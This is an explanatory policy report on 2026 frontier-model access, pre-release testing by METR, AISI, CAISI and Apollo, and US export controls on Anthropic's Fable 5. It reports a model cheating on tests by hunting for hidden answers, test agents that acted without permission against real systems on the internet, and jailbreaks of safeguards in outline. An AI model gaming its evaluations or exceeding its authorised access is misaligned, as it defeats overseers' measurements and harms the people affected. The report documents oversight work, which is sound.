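Members of a private online group whom Anthropic hadn't chosen used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it, reportedly with help from a member who worked for one of its contractors. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic had "no evidence" that its own systems were affected, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. The group reportedly built simple websites with the model and carried out no attacks. It still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks after the announcement.

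David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have the model, but this was a guess. Each new recipient can repair more software, but also gives outsiders another possible way to reach the model. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need tools this powerful.

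The White House objected to Anthropic's proposal to add about 70 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint". On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new recipients in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. They had to meet its security requirements before they got the model. Fable came out about a week after the announcement, so these organisations had at most about a week to prepare, compared with nine weeks for the first group.

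Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by this measure is reasonable, but it tends to favour large suppliers. Outsiders also cannot easily check how Anthropic applied it, because the company declined to name the new recipients, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Kembery and Reed propose that developers commit in advance to conditions for granting access. That would have helped here, because an organisation that Anthropic turned down could at least have pointed to a published rule.

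European institutions had to wait too. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* describes anger among members of the European Parliament. One member, Sandro Gozi, argued that Europe "cannot depend on private companies" to understand its own weaknesses. At the start of June, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). By then, the American bank JPMorganChase had been a partner for almost eight weeks.

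At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might be the ideal place for this kind of work in the medium term. In October it moved Glasswing's members into the least restricted tier of its own access programme, and it still decides who qualifies.

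## What outside testers found before launch

Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to repair their own software. Developers also let a few outside organisations test new models for dangers before release. The testers include two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as well as private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They have found weaknesses, and developers have fixed many of them, but no outside tester appears to have stopped a release.

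### How an outside test runs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its launch in September 2026. By agreement with Anthropic, METR worked unpaid and examined only whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Anthropic gave METR API access for ten business days, and METR (2026) set the model five tasks. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary appeared in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its own safety tests.

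The developer also decides which version testers receive. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and final launch candidates. Testing an early version leaves more time to fix problems, but the developer may change the model afterward. Some testers also get a version without the usual safeguards, so they can see what a criminal could do with the model after getting past them.

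If the testers find a fault, they report it privately and the developer decides what to do. Publication comes last, and the developer usually has some control over it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) changed none of its conclusions as a result, but noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

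### Days of access

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected access times from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table adds two later tests from METR's own summaries, for Opus 5.5 and for Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) also had for ten business days.

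| Model | Launch | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
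| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The two figures for o3 may agree, since three weeks contain 15 working days. The table covers only tests with a disclosed length, and other testers may have had more time or less.

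The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most types of serious risk and most testing methods. Only GPT-5's testing period came close. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025, four weeks before launch, and sent OpenAI its preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI then had six days to act on them, compared with three for o1-preview. In three days, a developer can adjust a filter but would struggle to retrain a model and test it again.

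Outside testers sometimes don't have enough time to assess a model before launch. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February.

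### What the government institutes found in 2025

AISI had much longer to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse. It also stopped banning the testers' accounts so that they could keep attacking the safeguards.

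The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and AISI would try again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some faults in how OpenAI had configured the product let harmful material through without triggering its moderation. OpenAI fixed these and trained some of its classifiers further. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and so many flagged attempts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the jailbreak was ready. OpenAI made repairs both before and after the two launches, and it mentions no delay to either.

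CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, and used that time to learn how the system worked. It made its best-known finding, two security flaws, only after launch. Under certain conditions, the flaws would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

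The preview helped, but users had the faulty product before anyone knew about the fault. If a rule had required testing to end on launch day, it would have missed the fault.

Both institutes also attacked successive versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, they found universal jailbreaks and ways of disguising harmful requests, and Anthropic redesigned parts of the system in response. This work also went through many rounds, so the faults can't be neatly sorted into those fixed before launch and those fixed after. There is no sign that the work delayed the release of either model.

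### A model that cheated on its test

METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, in some tasks the model looked for the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

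The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts attempts that involved cheating. It is about 11 hours if they count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. When METR discarded those attempts, it got 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR concluded that none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This judgement may well have been right, but it was less independent than a measurement by METR would have been. METR had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5 that month. It ran that model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these weren't enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026).

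METR drew some comfort from the cheating because OpenAI had noticed similar misbehaviour internally and reported it, which suggested it might also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if a future model seemed better behaved, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A tester with a few weeks of API access can't tell whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour.

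OpenAI responded partly by shifting responsibility to users. Its system card advises them to supervise GPT-5.6 when it writes code over long periods. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* objects that users who know little about programming probably won't notice a problem until it has caused damage.

### Tests that reached real people

Testers discovered some dangerous behaviour only because a test went wrong. On 28 July 2026, seven weeks after METR published its summary on Mythos 5, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had been running a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent had acted without permission on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident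 within about an hour of discovering it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 43 runs used Mythos 5, and that these included nine of the ten runs in question. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then, and the model ran without the safeguards that protect the public version. The rate of about one run in five is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users would see, but it does show a tendency that matters to anyone who gives such a model a long task and an internet connection.

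In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it happened to notice a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how these records led Anthropic to a fourth, older incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into a real system in January 2026, before the model's launch. AISI then had three working days with the model and CAISI a week, but the evidence was in Anthropic's files, and neither would have found it by testing the model.

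### Advice without the power to refuse

GPT-5.6 is probably the closest outsiders have come to holding back a release before launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government what the models could do and, at the government's request, limited the 26 June launch to a small group of trusted partners. General release began about two weeks later. METR published its report on the same day as the limited launch, but the request came from the government.

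METR, Apollo and the institutes do this work voluntarily and can only advise, unlike the regulators that Carpenter and Ezell study. METR warned that the GPT-5.6 evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". It still called the evaluation an excellent step forward, and for now it prefers to try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

Testers' advice has worked well when the developer already wanted to fix the fault. OpenAI had good reason to stop strangers from impersonating its users, and did so in a day. Getting a fix is harder when it would delay the launch or remove a popular feature. Testers then have to rely mainly on publicity, which is less effective if the company must approve what they publish.

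### Testers inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release can't provide a meaningful safety assessment. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's own monitoring. The paper gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which happened much earlier in development than any final test. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

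Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that month to let outsiders work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

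OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. It signed agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
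- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report, although Transluce may say if the removals affected its conclusions. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, including any alarming findings about unreleased models that the public won't see.

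Apollo faces a different restriction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the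 relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. That seems right, though the programme still gives assessors far more access than a week with an API would.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic from October and November 2026 show what greater access can change. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

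The outside reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this much more to what the models couldn't yet do than to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After reading passages left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. Because the low-risk conclusion rests mostly on the models' limits, it needs to be checked again for each more capable model, and Anthropic released several in the months after the period the report covered.

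METR had much more internal evidence for its next review, of the risk from AI speeding up AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but this time it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Readers can't fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day. METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help rival developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove anything non-public, a broader right than the one it had announced for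 METR's embedded staff. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would have been useful for other experts to see it. The October reviewers saw less, but Anthropic let them publish everything they wrote.

Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR does refuse payment for this work, and its willingness to contradict Anthropic about the threshold counts in its favour, but neither fact answers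 the objection about authority.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. On this view, even an inspector with full access and the power to refuse would have to rely heavily on judgement, which is a good reason to publish as much of the evidence as possible.

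### Everyday harms

Almost all of this testing concerns hacking, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, laboratory planning, and cyberattacks. METR's part covered automated AI research, models copying themselves beyond human control, and sabotage, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. A hospital could not use these results to estimate how often the model gets a dose wrong.

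Developers test for everyday harms, but mostly by themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 cites outside testing to support its conclusion about AI research, while its results on child safety and mental health come from the company's standard evaluations. There are partial exceptions. Outside researchers looked for flaws in DALL·E 2 before its preview, doctors tested ChatGPT Health for OpenAI, and Transluce's pilot includes manipulation. But none of the outside tests in the table checked whether a model flatters people, misses an emergency or does a child's homework.

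The emphasis on severe misuse is defensible if testers are scarce, because a model that helped someone start an epidemic could do more harm than one that wrote many bad essays. Governments also have expertise on weapons that companies lack. However, other people can test for everyday harms, such as a doctor who can judge triage advice but doesn't know how to attack a classifier.

The Mount Sinai team questioned ChatGPT Health for three days, about as long as AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. Doctors with their cases ready could run a similar test before launch without needing much more time than developers already allow, if the developer gave them access.

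## The US government's control over releases in 2026

Outside testers can only advise a developer, but in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release. Two weeks later it got OpenAI to hold back another. President Trump had just signed an executive order on reviewing new models, and the review was supposedly voluntary.

### What the June order set up

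Trump delayed an earlier version of the order because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), and signed a slimmer one on 2 June. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that a longer review period would slow product releases.

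Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mainly about hacking. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' skill at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

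The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government can choose together. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March and allowed the full period, a trusted partner such as a bank or power company could start using it on 31 March. Everyone else would get it when the developer decided that the partners had had enough time.

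The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. But another clause expressly preserves the powers officials have under other laws, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Another part of the order tells agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the review wouldn't show whether a new model's medical advice is safe, because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities.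 ChatGPT Health's missing suicide banner, for example, would not have affected the result.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), Fox Business cites several people who said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of the new order. But the agencies had until August to write the framework, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

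Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private groups and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn.

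After a series of tense calls, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

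After talks the following Monday, officials were still convinced that users could disable some of the guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

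According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

### What the bypass could do

Administration officials and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the dispute:

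| Disputed point | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass unlocked | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | A few minor flaws that were already known, and code exploiting one of them |
| Who had found it | Amazon and five other companies | Amazon |
| How Anthropic responded | It brushed off the concerns and would not fix the fault or withdraw Fable | It never refused a fix, but the first call gave no details and demanded withdrawal within 90 minutes |

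Much of the government's account comes from unnamed officials. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The claim that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings would be important if true, but it also comes from an unnamed official, and the version in We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, is second-hand.

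Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the best public account of the decision from a named official when he appeared before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he wouldn't confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, but did not describe what CAISI had found.

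In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that it gave weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code for exploiting one of them. If this is right, attackers could still get elsewhere almost everything the suspension denied them.

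That conclusion rests largely on Anthropic's word. The company ran the tests while it was trying to get its product back, and its post lists the models but not the prompts or answers. An open letter from more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders offers some outside support, making a similar argument. But even if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the same trick might have unlocked something worse that Amazon hadn't tried. Anthropic says the trick exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while the official who spoke to Fox Business said it exposed all of them.

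Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published that judgement itself, though doing so could have helped settle the matter. If Anthropic described the judgement correctly, it is hard to reconcile with Kessler's suggestion that CAISI's work lay behind the controls, although strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

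To return Fable to service, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests. By Anthropic's count, it stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, but it is one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws without any trick. If Anthropic was right about the danger, the classifier barely hindered attackers and made Fable more annoying to use, whereas if the officials were right, it fixed a serious vulnerability.

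Lutnick didn't say which. The announcement lifting the controls cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion normally means a product ends up with someone who shouldn't have it.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to rate jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities that existing tools don't, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into an attack, or was easy for other people to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. This would probably score high for ease and very low for new abilities. Officials might have scored it differently in June, but they and Anthropic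 would have known which scores they disagreed on.

### Whether export law covers a chatbot

Lutnick relied on export controls, which the government usually applies to things like weapons parts and advanced computer chips. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how they might apply here. The rules cover technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it had never applied export controls to AI models or access to them.

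The law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have affected the company's foreign employees and hardly any users. The government could also argue that some of Fable's answers were exports, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks.

It is much less clear whether a foreigner who only uses an American model over the internet receives an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered online software, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign use would need the further justification that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

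Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permission for new models without a plausible basis in statute. The government used export law, which may have been the wrong statute. That question stayed open because Anthropic complied and the controls lasted less than three weeks. Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that a licence application gets, and said none was required.

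### GPT-5.6 and the thirteen-day preview

OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released them to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who those partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI opened the models to everyone the next day.

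The government had some reason for caution. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the largest of the models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of hacking ability while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

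OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether honest users could still do their work. Neither the company nor the government appears to have published the results. METR's report on how often Sol cheated in tests came out on the day the preview began, so its findings didn't come from the preview. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the thirteen-day preview revealed a fault, gave defenders useful time or only delayed the launch.

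The preview was probably better for finding false alarms than jailbreaks. A security company that can't get help with a routine patch will complain, but it has little reason to spend two weeks attacking the filter. The thirteen days also left little time for repairs. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, so a flaw that a partner reported on the first day might not have been fixed by the public launch.

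OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It cooperated because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. It had good reason to think so, having seen Anthropic lose two models two weeks earlier.

### A framework that the public can't read

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final. It did not release the document, say how it would measure models or give a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It still hadn't released the framework by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework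 covered and who had been allowed to read it.

Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them. But the government could, without revealing any test questions, tell the public how long a review takes, who chooses the trusted partners and how a company can challenge a decision.

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. For safety, review before release matters most for these models, because no order like the one on Fable could recall downloaded copies. The exclusion is easier to defend on competitive grounds. CAISI has assessed Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but their makers don't have to wait for an American agency before releasing them. Delaying only American open models might push users towards Chinese ones, and the same dangerous abilities would still be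 available.

In September, the administration reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before Britain's AISI does. Conner notes that the framework leaves open whether companies are prevented from sharing models with foreign governments. A government may reasonably want to be the first to learn that a company in its own country has built a powerful hacking tool. But if AISI had to wait while US agencies used their full 30 days, developers would have to delay their releases or give AISI even less than the three working days it had with Claude Opus 4.6 before launch. Americans benefit from AISI's testing too, since it found weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards that the company then fixed.

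### Who does the testing

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

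In October the White House planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials from the Commerce Department to the White House, blaming coordination problems at the department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The officials would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The same month, Trump made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI.

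Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and publishing the centre's evaluations would be a good way to tell whether they had. But by August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

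It still publishes some work. By early December, the news page of its parent institute, NIST, included an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. The page also listed draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, open for comment until February 2027. It doesn't appear to list a report on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, the two American models whose release the government held up.

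### Licensing by another name

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order was in practice creating an involuntary approval system, and treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as proof. The Center for American Progress, a think tank with different politics, reached much the same conclusion. Kessler gave them some of their best evidence when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't.

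A formal licence would be easier on developers in some ways. A medical device maker knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants and how long a decision usually takes, and can reapply after a refusal. In June, Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no set date for an answer.

The case for some such power is still strong. If someone found a way to turn a public chatbot into a skilled hacker, attackers could do great damage while officials held a public consultation. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, defended the controls on these grounds, saying the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and grounded in technical facts. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But using an emergency power requires evidence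 of an emergency, and the government has not shown the public any.

Critics also worry about favouritism. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was fighting the company in court. When the export controls arrived, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated them as further proof that the Pentagon had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. These events suggest retaliation, but that doesn't explain everything the government did. Two weeks later officials also held back OpenAI, which was on good enough terms with the Pentagon to have a contract for classified work. The Commerce Department also didn't prolong the dispute with Anthropic.

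The more lasting danger is that secret rules make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that names its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. Nothing suggests this has happened, but if it did, the public might never find out, because the government doesn't have to publish its list of trusted partners.

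A review like this may also favour large companies. During the suspension, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and it later promised dedicated teams and computing power for the government's tests. A company with thirty employees could hardly do that, but few companies of that size build models near the frontier, so the disadvantage may fall mostly on small customers. For thirteen days, OpenAI's chosen partners could build products with GPT-5.6 while their competitors waited. Large developers don't clearly benefit either, since the only two developers the government is known to have held back in June were among the largest in the world.

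Foreign customers have a different complaint. A company in Germany that relied on Fable lost it overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. The risk seems real, though nineteen days is too short to show how many customers would switch.

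### What a statute could change

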